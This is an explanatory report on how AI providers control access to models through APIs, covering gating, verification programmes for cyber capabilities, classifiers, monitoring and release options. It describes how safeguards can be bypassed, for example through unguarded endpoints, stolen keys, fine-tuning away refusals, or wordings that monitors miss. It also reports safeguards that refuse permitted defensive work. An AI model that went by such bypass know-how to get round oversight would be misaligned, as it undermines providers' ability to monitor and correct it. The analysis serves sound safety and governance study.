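# Mediated access to AI models: what providers control through an API, and what they lose when others run the model

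## What stands between a user and an AI model

Access to an AI model is mediated when users reach the model through a party that can see each request, refuse it, and change how it treats the next one. Most use of the leading AI models is mediated. A person types into an app, or a program sends text over the internet, and a company runs the model on its own machines and sends back the answer. Access is unmediated when users run a copy of the model themselves and nobody else handles their requests. Many of the safety measures that AI companies announce, such as closing an abuser's account or blocking an answer about nerve agents, work only when access is mediated.

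Under mediated access, the user does not have the model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces and that makes up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Weights are expensive to produce but very cheap to copy. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the field by a large group of experts, estimated the computing cost of training Google's Gemini at $191 million and noted that the weights of Llama-3.1-405B, then among the best downloadable models, fit on a USB stick.

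Running a trained model to get an answer is called inference. A program splits the user's text into tokens (pieces about the length of a short word), turns them into numbers and combines those numbers with the model's weights to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The calculation doesn't depend on who is asking or what they have paid. Training can give a model a tendency to decline some requests, and a copy of the weights includes that tendency, although someone who holds the weights can often train it away. Separate programs, which somebody has to run around the model, handle identity checks, logging and pricing, so a copy of the weights doesn't include them.

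The provider, the organisation that runs inference for users, stands between a user and an AI model. The developer is the organisation that trained the model. Often one company is both. A provider that runs a model someone else trained is called a host.

### One request, from key to bill

Suppose a small firm sells a tool that summarises contracts. A customer uploads a contract, and the firm's program sends the text to an endpoint, the network address where the AI model's provider receives requests. The program follows the provider's API, the rules for formatting requests.

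Along with the text, the firm sends a key, a long secret string that the provider issued when the firm signed up. The provider's server uses the key to find the firm's account. It then checks that the account is in good standing, is allowed to use the requested model, and has not sent too many requests in the last minute. If any check fails, the server returns an error without running the model.

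Next the provider can inspect the contract. A safety classifier, which is a separate and usually much smaller program, scores the text for signs of a forbidden purpose. The provider can then stop the request, add its own instructions ahead of the firm's text, or send the request to a weaker model. The model generates an answer token by token, as described above, and a second classifier can check it. Many services send out an answer piece by piece while the model is still producing it, so this second check has to run during generation and may cut a reply off halfway.

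The provider then takes two last steps that the customer never notices. It writes a log entry, which may contain the full text of the request and the answer or only the time, the account and the number of tokens. It also adds to the firm's bill, normally by multiplying the number of input tokens and the number of output tokens each by a price.

Real systems have more steps than these, and the order varies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the survey's next edition, lists other places where a deployer can monitor and intervene: the hardware, the pattern of a user's behaviour over time, the model's internal computations, and its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Possible responses include logging, filtering or altering content, flagging an account and shutting the system down. The report rates input and output filters as very effective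 against accidental harm and misuse, but notes that they require extra computing and that some attacks get past them.

Along this path the provider can refuse, alter, price and record requests. These powers give it four levers, which cover most of the subject. Gating decides who may use a model or one of its capabilities, mainly at the key and account check. Conditions are the rules and technical limits on what an admitted user can do, and they act through the classifiers, added instructions and the model's own training. Cost acts through the bill and caps on use. Monitoring starts with the log and whatever the classifiers flag. The levers overlap. For instance, monitoring can lead to a ban, which is a form of gating, and a limit on requests per minute both rations computing power and slows down an attacker.

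More than one party can hold these levers. The contract firm mediates its own customers' access, so each customer reaches the model through two gatekeepers. Companies can also divide the levers between them. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to Anthropic's Claude models by more than one route. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic manages the machines that run the model, sets the rate limits and processes the data, while AWS handles access and billing. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS hosts the model, sets the rate limits and processes the data itself. A customer could switch between the two and see little difference in the answers, even though a different company would control the limits and the data.

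### Three questions

Three things determine whether access counts as mediated: whether anyone other than the user can refuse a request, whether anyone else can see it, and whether anyone else can change how the system treats the next one.

Each of the three questions rules out an arrangement that resembles mediation but falls short of it. A party that sees requests but cannot refuse them can only observe. One that can refuse requests without seeing their content has to decide based on who is asking. The third question, whether the party can change its controls later, separates a service from a product with built-in restrictions. A company could ship a model with a filter that refuses some requests, but once one user found a way past it, every copy would stay open to the same trick for good. A provider that learns of the trick can quickly change its filter for all users at once. The *International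 AI Safety Report 2026* draws the same contrast, noting that hosts of closed models can roll out a fix everywhere, while the developer of a downloadable model cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt an update.

"See" needs more care than the other two because a provider's software can examine a request that no employee reads and no disk stores. Under zero data retention, which many regulated firms ask for, the provider analyses requests and answers and then discards them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes a newer Anthropic arrangement, in which the records used to detect misuse can be kept in the customer's own cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys. When an automated system flags something, the alert goes to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic reads it. In both arrangements the answer to the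 second question is yes at the moment of the request, because software that the provider controls examines the text. The arrangements differ in who can look later, which determines how much monitoring is possible.

Some providers now try to make themselves unable to read what users send. Cohere, a Canadian developer, sells a service in which it runs the model for one customer at a time. Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that ordinary encryption protects data on disk and on the network but leaves text readable in memory while the model works on it. To close this gap, Cohere uses confidential computing, in which the hardware shields memory even from whoever operates the machine. It also plans to publish its serving software so that outside auditors can confirm that nothing leaks. Such a provider can still cut off a customer, but it has given up most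 of its ability to tell when it should.

### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) is a standard statement of the idea that a developer might, for safety, keep a model's weights and only let others use the model. Its main example is OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model that approved users could reach through an API but nobody could download. Researchers at the time were debating "publication norms", meaning which models, code and papers to release and which to hold back. Shevlane thought this debate overlooked another option, which was to let people use a model without giving them a file they could copy and inspect. Laboratories that make DNA to order already work this way. They screen each order and send the customer the DNA, but keep the machine that makes it.

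Shevlane sorts the controls into two families. Use controls govern who uses the system, for what, and how. Some are in the software, such as a classifier on the model's answers, and others are in the procedure for getting access. A developer that does not want its language model to diagnose illness could strip medical text from the training data, or it could leave the model alone, vet its users and turn away anyone who wants it for diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls stop the user from escaping the use controls by altering the system or building another like it. If a developer carefully trains a model without some dangerous ability and then publishes the weights and code, someone else can retrain it to have that ability. Someone without the weights can also reproduce a model by training a new one on its answers. He calls this model stealing (a more neutral word is distillation)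 and suggests query quotas as a check on it.

Shevlane argues that publishing most of a model and withholding only the dangerous part would fail, because partial disclosure works for facts but not for know-how. A government can reveal one fact about its arsenal and conceal another. Instructions and software, however, have many good and bad applications, and he finds "no sweet spot" at which a user knows enough for the good ones only, because anyone who knows enough to use the technology at all can use it for anything.

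Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that researchers at Microsoft built in 2019. They worried that it would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the code that turns its calculations into sentences. The chatbot could not reply without that code, but users could get it working with substitute code they found online. Shevlane allows that people determined enough to look for the missing code may, on average, have been more responsible than the rest, but this is a very imprecise way to steer use. He adds that a model shared as information, whoever receives it, cannot be taken back and can be passed on.

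The argument is stronger against withholding parts of a finished model than against changing what the model learns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which removing harmful material from the training data was ten times more effective than defences added afterwards at resisting malicious fine-tuning (further training that changes how an existing model behaves). Removing such material is a sweet spot of a sort, but a coarse one. It seems to work better for whole fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, and it can remove useful abilities too. Shevlane anticipated this coarseness, pointing out that the smaller versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released first in 2019 as the less dangerous ones, were also less capable at harmless work.

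Structured access can also apply to a model that runs on the user's own hardware. Shevlane describes ways to lock such a model, such as adding extra weights so that it breaks if anyone alters it, or training it to perform well only when given a secret key. He calls this an uphill struggle and expects it mainly where a connection is unreliable, as in a self-driving car. A developer has far more control over a remote model, because it can monitor use, change the rules and shut out people who break them. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a shorter essay by Shevlane, connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that by the time a technology's effects are plain it is often too late to reverse them. A developer that still holds the model can restrict or withdraw access if harmful effects appear. This assumes that the developer notices them and is willing to act, and that the same capability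 is not by then available elsewhere.

### Why one way round the checkpoint matters

Computer security researchers had worked out much of this decades earlier, for machines that many people shared. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) describe a protected subsystem, which is a set of programs and data in which only those programs can touch the data and everyone else has to go through fixed entry points. A model behind an API fits this description closely, with the weights as the data and the endpoints as the entry points.

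"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" lists complete mediation among its eight design principles: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The paper describes this as the main foundation of a protection system. The rule applies even during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when designers tend to relax. It requires a foolproof way to identify where each request comes from. The paper also advises caution about the common shortcut of relying on a recent approval instead of checking again, since that approval may have lapsed.

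Violations at an AI provider could include a test endpoint that engineers leave running without its classifiers, an old version of a model that stays online behind last year's filter, or a revoked key that works for another hour because one server has not received the revocation.

A small gap does more damage than its size suggests, because attackers choose their route. If a provider has ten endpoints, and nine block 99 percent of requests for help with some crime while the tenth blocks none, the average block rate is 89 percent, but a criminal who knows about the tenth can get every request through. If the tenth endpoint also lacks logging, the worst requests go unrecorded and attempts at the other nine fall, so misuse appears to be declining.

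No large system fully meets the standard. Saltzer and Schroeder explained that preventing all unauthorised use is a negative goal, and that to prove they had met it, designers would have to show that they had anticipated every possible threat. An attacker also still has to work to find a hidden gap. The principle is therefore most useful for finding weaknesses, by asking of any control on an AI model which routes to the model bypass it.

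### From fully closed to fully open

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven options developers have for releasing a model, in a scheme adapted from work by the researcher Rishi Bommasani. The table below follows that scheme and adds a column showing who stands between the user and the model. The example in the bottom row comes from the 2025 report.

| Form of release | What an outsider can do | Example | Who stands in the path |
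|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) | No outside requests exist |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one app or website | Midjourney v7 | The provider |
| API access | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | The provider |
| API access to fine-tuning | Also adapt the model to their own needs, on the provider's machines | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | The provider |
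| Open-weight | Download the model and run it | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 | Nobody, if the user runs it |
| Weights, data and code under a restrictive licence | Also study and rerun the training, within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) | Nobody, if the user runs it |
| Fully open | The same, with no restrictions on use | GPT-NeoX (EleutherAI) | Nobody, if the user runs it |

A provider can give users more freedom by moving from an app to an API, or from an API to fine-tuning, and reverse the move if it regrets it, but it cannot undo publishing the weights. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which puts off casual users, but copies remain on other people's disks. Once the weights are public, the remaining distinctions between types of release are largely legal. A licence may forbid harmful uses, but the *International AI Safety Report* observes that it does not physically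 stop anyone who ignores it.

The range also doesn't show how many people receive access, only how much of the model the developer hands over. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, treats this as a separate choice, since a developer can open hosted, API or downloadable access to everyone or restrict it to a selected group. She considers a restricted download unreliable as a technical control, because researchers share things with colleagues and the developer cannot monitor this, though she grants that it still creates some obstacle. She gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. In 2022 its maker, Stability AI, offered hosted access first and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

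### Five hard cases

The three questions are quick to answer at both ends of the range, but they are more useful in the middle, where the usual labels "open" and "closed" are misleading.

| Case | Can someone else refuse a request? | Can someone else see it? | Can someone else change how the system treats the next one? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning service | Yes, the provider | Yes | Yes | Mediated |
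| Open weights served by another firm | Yes, the host | Yes, the host | Yes, for the host's own customers | Mediated by the host; the developer has no part in it |
| Weights sent to vetted academics (AlphaFold 3) | No, only the download | No | No | Unmediated after one check |
| Sealed copy in a customer's data centre | Yes, at least by withdrawing the service | Software can; by the operator's account, its staff cannot | Yes, while the operator controls updates | Mediated, with little monitoring |
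| Stolen key | Yes | Yes, under the wrong name | Yes | Mediated, after gating has failed |

A fine-tuning service lets customers modify a model, but the modified copy stays on the provider's machines. The checks around the model therefore remain in place even if fine-tuning removes behavior the provider trained into it. Requests made with a stolen API key also pass through the provider's classifiers and are logged, but the provider attributes them to the key's owner and bills the owner for them.

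The test has limits when a firm hosts another developer's open-weight model. The host has the same powers over each request as any other provider, but a user who is refused can take the request to a different host, or download the weights and run the model at home. The test's questions cover only one request, while complete mediation covers every route to the model. A host can therefore check every request it receives without access to the model being completely mediated.

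Google DeepMind restricts who can get the weights of AlphaFold 3, but approved researchers download their own copy. The system, which Google DeepMind developed with its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and other biological molecules. When it appeared in May 2024, scientists could use it only on the developer's server. Critics objected, and the release of code and weights that November addressed their complaint, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use*. The code is public, but researchers who want the weights must fill in Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* access request, which asks for their name, country and institution. Only non-commercial organisations qualify, Google decides at its sole discretion, and recipients must not share the file outside their organisation. According to Boston University's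 instructions for its staff, applicants wait some hours or days, then receive an email with a download link.

After that, the scientist runs the model on a local machine with a single command, and Google cannot see their queries. The hosted server is still available, but Google DeepMind notes that it handles a more limited set of molecules, so running the model locally offers more capability as well as privacy. Each file carries an identifier unique to the request form, and the company may store records of access and download to investigate breaches. If a copy turned up in public, Google could probably tell whose it was. That may deter people and would help in a lawsuit, but it could not stop anyone from using the model to make predictions. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder called attempts to control information after its release "putting strings on information", and they judged the few systems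 that tried it to be incomplete.

The university can become a mediator. On its form, Google asks whether the applicant plans to give colleagues access, for example through a shared computing cluster. If the applicant shares the model this way, the cluster's administrators can inspect or refuse a researcher's job, though Google still cannot.

The sealed copy is the newest of the five and the hardest to classify. On 2 December 2026 Amazon announced that customers could have Claude run in their own data centres, on equipment that AWS installs and operates. The customer supplies the space and power. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) promises "Zero Operator Access", meaning that the staff who run the machines cannot access the data on them, and says that the model's developer cannot access customers' content either. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI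 to customers' on-premises environments*, takes this to mean that neither company can see the customer's work. OpenAI's models are becoming available in the same way, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026).

The weights are therefore in the customer's building, but AWS and Anthropic keep most of the control that providers usually lose in that situation. Business Quarter reports that the installation stays linked to a regular AWS region for management, although the customer's data remains on site. *Claude on-premises* (Cornelißen, 2026), which reviewed the announcements for a German trade site, found that AWS and Anthropic decide which models arrive, when, and in which countries. It found no statement that the customer owns the weights or could take them elsewhere. If the two companies withdraw a model, or a government bans its export, the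 customer has no say.

So the answers to the first and third questions are yes, and the second is in doubt. A safety classifier could run inside the sealed equipment and refuse a request that no outsider will ever read. But the developer's staff would have no way to tell whether a customer was slowly assembling something dangerous over many harmless-looking requests. The customer would have to do that monitoring, and while it can watch its own employees, it may have little reason to report itself. All this assumes the seal works as described, and Cornelißen found no independent check of it.

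Google sells a comparable arrangement for its Gemini models. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes hardware that protects the weights from the customer and the customer's prompts from Google. Google Cloud also offers the underlying system in an air-gapped version, with no connection to outside networks, where Google has less control over changes. It can still improve a filter or retire a model, but the change takes effect only when someone brings the update on site and the customer accepts it.

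## Gating: who is admitted, and to which capabilities

A provider can turn a user away before seeing any of their requests. Screening can be as light as a sign-up form, but for AI models that can break into computer systems, the strictest screening now includes a review by the US government.

OpenAI's gating was fairly strict at first. When it opened its GPT-3 API in June 2020, developers had to join a waiting list, and they needed OpenAI's approval before launching a product built on the model. Staff could stop a risky product before it had any users, but they had to judge it from the developer's description. In November 2021 the company dropped the waiting list for developers in supported countries. A year later it stopped requiring developers to register their applications and relied on automated and manual monitoring instead. The models of that time could write spam and abusive text but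 gave little help with anything deadly, so catching people after they had misused a model was usually good enough.

A proposal that circulated among AI safety researchers in 2024 would restrict access to biology capabilities separately, because they could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer would remove biology, above all virology and synthetic biology, from its ordinary model's training data. It would then fine-tune a second copy on the missing material and offer it through a separate endpoint. Users of that endpoint would submit a passport and pay perhaps five times the normal price, which would discourage casual use and help fund the checks. Automated monitors would score every request, and human experts would read the most suspicious ones. Anyone caught seeking a weapon would be permanently banned and reported to the FBI.

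Requiring a passport to open an account makes it harder for a banned user to return. Suppose an attacker who is an amateur with weapons but skilled at evading monitors needs 100 answers to get real help with a weapon, and the monitors catch each request only 5 percent of the time. The chance that all 100 requests get past them is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 percent, so the provider catches the attacker 99.4 percent of the time. If the attacker could open a new account after each ban, each account would last for about 20 requests, and five or six accounts would be enough. This calculation assumes that the attacker needs many answers and that each request carries a fresh risk of detection. The first assumption fails if a single very good answer is enough. The second fails if the attacker finds a wording that the monitors always miss, because sending more requests then adds no risk.

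The proposal offered no such gate for hacking capabilities, because any model good at programming could also be used for cybercrime. The most elaborate gates in 2026 nevertheless restrict access to those capabilities.

### Forms of gating

Most users go through only light checks. Confirming an email address gives the provider an account to ban, but the account is easy to replace. A payment card is harder to replace and loosely ties the account to a person or company. Paying customers can still be refused access, though. OpenAI warns customers that neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees admission to its cybersecurity programme.

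Providers also turn away whole regions. The same programme is unavailable in some places, and OpenAI will not approve accounts there whatever the applicant's record. A regional limit is easy to apply because nobody has to judge individuals, but it excludes every honest researcher in the region and misses any hostile one who can appear to be somewhere else.

For an identity check, customers provide a government photo ID, sometimes with a live selfie for comparison, or a company's legal name, address and registration number. Vetting of purpose is more demanding, because applicants must explain what they want to do and show that they already do it for a living. A provider that required this of everyone would have few customers, but it can require the heavier checks only for access to dangerous capabilities. Anthropic adopted this arrangement in stages during 2026.

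### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026 the company gave access through Project Glasswing only to selected organisations that look after critical software. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) put the group at about 40 organisations. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) counted about 50 at the start, among them Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. Another 150 joined in June, including companies in power, water, healthcare and communications.

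Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the gate was meant to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. A gate like this can succeed even if it lasts only a few months, provided that defenders use that time well.

Between April and July the partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). That count comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. But someone still has to fix each flaw, and the fix has to reach the machines that run the software. In October Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. A programme for a couple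 of hundred organisations also reaches few of the others who have systems to defend, such as regional hospitals and volunteers who maintain widely used code.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

At the start of June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a general release had to wait for safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough not to block defenders. As far as Anthropic knew, no developer had such safeguards.

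Later that month the company made the capability widely available by controlling its use much less precisely. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked even hacking-related work with legitimate purposes. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas, went first to Glasswing members, though US government restrictions temporarily interrupted their access.

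The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, dates from November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the same price for both and confirms that they are one model. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, Fable scores 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3 percent. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene, so the safeguards lower performance very little, at least on that test. Anthropic gives only the Mythos scores for the cybersecurity tests, such as 76.3 percent on CyScenarioBench, so these results don't show how much hacking ability the safeguards hold back.

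A developer can therefore gate a capability without training a second model. This is quicker and cheaper than the 2024 design for biology, and easier to reverse, because the provider can lift a safeguard for one customer and restore it the next day. It is also more fragile, because Fable has the same hacking ability as Mythos, and anyone who gets past Fable's safeguards can use that ability without applying for it as Mythos customers had to. In the 2024 design, the ordinary model would never have learned the dangerous material.

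Anthropic's third way to offer the capability is to give customers the model's results without direct access to the model. Since August, its product Claude Security has used Mythos to scan business customers' code. Customers receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs but cannot give Mythos instructions. Anthropic reasons that the risk is greatest when users can steer the model directly. A list of flaws in somebody else's program would still be useful to an attacker, so the safety of this approach depends largely on whether customers scan only code they own.

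### The Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's general models block most cyber work, which also hinders people whose job is to defend computers, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The Cyber Verification Program lets these people apply for lighter safeguards. At first it had a single tier and covered only the Opus and Sonnet models, which rank below Mythos. Since 6 October 2026 it has had three tiers, all of which include Mythos. The table below follows the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. In a penetration test, specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. A red team is a group that plays the attacker, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw.

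| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a reported flaw is real | Authorised penetration testing, red teaming, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals with a paid account | Organisations with an Enterprise or API account | Organisations with an Enterprise or API account |
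| Evidence | Proof of identity and a description of the work | Also proof of a record in security testing | Also proof of authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow |
| Users | No default limit; an individual's approval covers one person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security the applicant must attest to | Multi-factor login, API keys replaced at least every seven days | Also phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, limits on outbound network traffic, background checks | Also single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
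| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

The rules about keys exist because anyone who copies a vetted firm's key gets the firm's access without being vetted. Weekly replacement limits how long a stolen key works. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys, and Anthropic recommends that the customer's software instead prove its identity and receive a credential that soon expires. The published rules for the two upper tiers are inconsistent, since applicants attest that they replace their keys every seven days, but the set-up instructions for API accounts require them to turn keys off.

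Anthropic still bans some uses in every tier, including mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Approval changes only the safeguards on cyber work. A team that Anthropic has approved to attack a power grid gets no more help with virology than any other customer, because biology has its own verification programme.

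Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access, the top tier, in depth. The rules do not specify what officials check or whether they can veto an applicant. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier, and according to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, from October, they need no new approval for the current models. Running critical infrastructure isn't enough to qualify, so a power company that wants to defend its network should use Defense Access.

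The earlier version also lists reasons an organisation might not be admitted. Its main business may lie outside defence, or Anthropic may be unable to confirm who it is. Someone in its country might be able to divert the capability or compel the organisation to share access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Because these criteria concern an applicant's circumstances, an honest firm can fail to meet them.

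### A penetration-testing firm applies

Suppose a nine-person firm tests the websites of retailers and small banks. Its staff use Claude through a Team plan, but the model keeps refusing to write exploits for flaws they have found, so they need Red Team Access.

A Team plan qualifies only for Defense Access, so the firm first opens an API account. Anthropic treats the two accounts as separate organisations, and approval for one doesn't carry over to the other. An administrator signs in to the verification portal, applies as a business, and enters the firm's legal name, address and registration number. The firm must then attest to the security controls in the table, which may be the most expensive step. If the testers use their own laptops, for example, the firm has to buy and manage machines for them.

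The firm must then prove that it does the work it claims to do. A larger competitor could do this with any one of these in its own name: a testing accreditation such as CREST, full membership of the international forum for incident response teams, authority to assign entries in the CVE catalogue of known software flaws, or a recent credit in that catalogue for finding a flaw. Our firm has none of these, but it can use a route for smaller companies that requires all of the following: a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two testers with recognised certificates in offensive security, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic prefers links that it can check independently, such as a certificate issuer's directory, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

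The firm cannot edit or withdraw its application after submitting it. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but says high demand is slowing reviews. If the firm already meets the requirements for Defense Access, it gets that tier while it waits.

After approval, the administrator still has to turn on the new access by assigning it to a separate workspace and adding the testers, who must all belong to the team named in the application. Every administrator counts towards the limit of 75 users. That hardly matters for nine people, but an organisation that exceeds the limit loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within it.

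The firm's approval covers only internal use, which means work on its own code and systems, so it still cannot use the model for its actual business of testing other people's. For that it needs a second approval, for a managed service, with a target of about a week. The firm must explain on the form how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive, and a company officer has to sign off. The testers can then point the model at a client's website, provided that the client gets only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, never the model's raw output. Each further service needs its own approval. If the firm serves customers without approval, Anthropic can remove it from the programme.

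At the published targets this takes about three weeks, which may be too long for a firm in the middle of a contract. Anthropic also accepts applications for products that use the model for defensive work, as long as customers can't see the model's raw output. It doesn't yet accept products that let customers direct the model. If it did, a vetted company could give its customers the same capability without anyone vetting them.

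### Small firms and independent researchers

The evidence rules favour established firms. A new company with excellent staff may have to wait until it is a year old, unless it earns an accreditation or is credited under its own name with finding a flaw. A consultant who works alone cannot meet the requirement for two certified testers, and anyone who applies as an individual can get only Defense Access. Independent researchers have found many software flaws, and part of their work is to show that a flaw is real by exploiting it. Defense Access covers validating flaws but not developing exploits, and the line between the two may be hard to draw in practice.

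One applicant's account suggests that getting into the lower tier is manageable. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, Van de Meer (2026), a German blogger who finds and reports security flaws, describes applying in September, before the tiers existed. A classifier had interrupted his session and passed the work to a weaker model, although he wasn't planning an attack. The application required a photo ID, a form about his work, and evidence that anyone could check, for which he gave his blog and public profiles. He didn't resent the block, and wrote that he would have been more worried if there had been none. But his blog goes back to 2003, so he could prove a public record more easily than a researcher who works under a pseudonym or whose findings are all covered by confidentiality agreements.

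Anthropic has responded to complaints about delays by sorting applications by difficulty. In early October it aimed to reply to every applicant within seven business days. It now promises to answer simple Defense applications in two days, while harder cases can take longer. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days with better evidence. Approved users still have some permitted work refused, which Anthropic attributes to safeguards it is still refining.

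### OpenAI's trusted access

In April 2026, when a few dozen organisations had access to Mythos Preview, OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, once they had passed verification. Axios described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards checking who uses them.

OpenAI's programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response, and individuals can apply for it. Daybreak Red covers advanced testing and is for organisations only. Anthropic has much the same policy of offering individuals help with defence but reserving help with attack for organisations. The two companies differ in how they ration their best models. Anthropic gives every tier its strongest cyber model and varies the safeguards. Under Daybreak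 Blue, OpenAI relaxes refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol but keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. Daybreak Red relaxes Astra's safeguards too and adds access to a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, but the newer GPT-6 Cyber requires further approval. Daybreak customers may not use their access to serve outsiders, and OpenAI directs firms that want to do this to a separate partner programme.

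Individuals have to be at least 18, pay for a plan, prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key, a small device that stores a login credential. The key is meant to curb the trade in accounts, because a password for a vetted account is easy to steal or sell. According to FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models behind a physical security key*, a credential that cannot be phished, copied or synchronised makes a compromised account much harder and more expensive to create and resell. A vetted user could still send the key to a buyer, but would then have to do without it.

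Strict verification can also go wrong. OpenAI found a technical fault in its process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, and told their owners to apply again. It apologised and called the fault its own error, but it judges the new applications under its current rules and doesn't promise to restore anyone's access. Applicants who fail verification get no details about the checks, and support staff cannot overturn the result. Explaining a failure could help an impostor do better next time, but without an explanation an honest researcher has no way to correct a mistake.

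### What the checks can establish

A request to exploit a flaw in a bank's login page reads the same whether or not the bank has agreed to the test. BreachLock (2026), a penetration-testing firm that joined Anthropic's programme in July, says the programme exists because the model cannot distinguish legitimate from illegitimate work by the prompt alone. Vetting adds facts about the person asking, some much more reliable than others.

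Verified identity is the firmest basis for admitting a user. A passport, a matching face and a company registration are hard to fake together, and they give the police a name if something goes wrong. That should deter an ordinary criminal, but it will do less to deter an intelligence service, which can put forward real people who hold real passports and are in no danger of arrest at home.

A past record is nearly as reliable when a third party keeps it, because Anthropic can look up an accreditation or a security flaw credited to the applicant. A redacted contract is weaker evidence because the redactions hide the details needed to check it. A patient attacker could also build a genuine record by registering a company, waiting a year, hiring two certified testers and doing some real work. The time and expense would probably deter most attackers, but not the best-funded ones.

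The provider relies largely on the applicant's word about its purpose. In-house and government red teams confirm once, when they apply, that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but Anthropic doesn't see the permission for each later test. Applicants also attest to their own security controls, and firms run the background checks on their own staff.

Checks at admission cannot establish what a user will want a year later. A tester with a clean record may fall out with an employer or run into debt, and an approved firm may get a new owner. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access when it sees activity that breaks its policies. It needs records to detect such activity, so by default customers in the programme must let it retain their data.

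## Conditions: what an admitted user can make the model do

Admitted users still face limits on what the model will do for them. For example, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the company's commercial terms restrict using Claude to help build a rival language model, and a classifier at the endpoint can decline requests that would help with this. Anthropic could also train Claude itself to refuse. The same prohibition can therefore exist in the contract, in the model's training and in a check outside the model, and the effectiveness of these three would differ greatly if the customer obtained the weights.

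| Kind of condition | How it works | If the user held the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in a contract or usage policy | The customer agrees to it, and the provider can close the account or sue after a breach | It might still bind the user in law, but the provider could no longer cut off access |
| Limit that training builds into the model | The model lacks some knowledge, or tends to decline some requests | The user could often remove it with further training |
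| Limit at the endpoint | Separate programs check, block or reroute requests | It would be gone from the start, because the weights don't include those programs |

Contract rules cover conduct that software at the endpoint cannot detect, so the provider usually learns of a breach late, if at all. For example, a usage policy can forbid customers from posting machine-written hotel reviews as their own, but a request for a positive hotel review looks the same whatever the customer plans to do with it.

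The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, divides trained limits into two groups. Developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, mainly by filtering its training data, or they can train the model to refuse, by showing it examples of good refusals and rewarding answers that people or other models prefer. The Forum reports that a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to reverse refusal training. Missing knowledge is harder to restore, but users can supply some of it through further training or by pasting it into a request.

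*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways to govern AI models while they are in use. It finds that fine-tuning removes the controls inside the model, but controls on the platform around it can persist. Providers use both trained refusals and endpoint checks because determined users sometimes get past either one.

### How a safety classifier works

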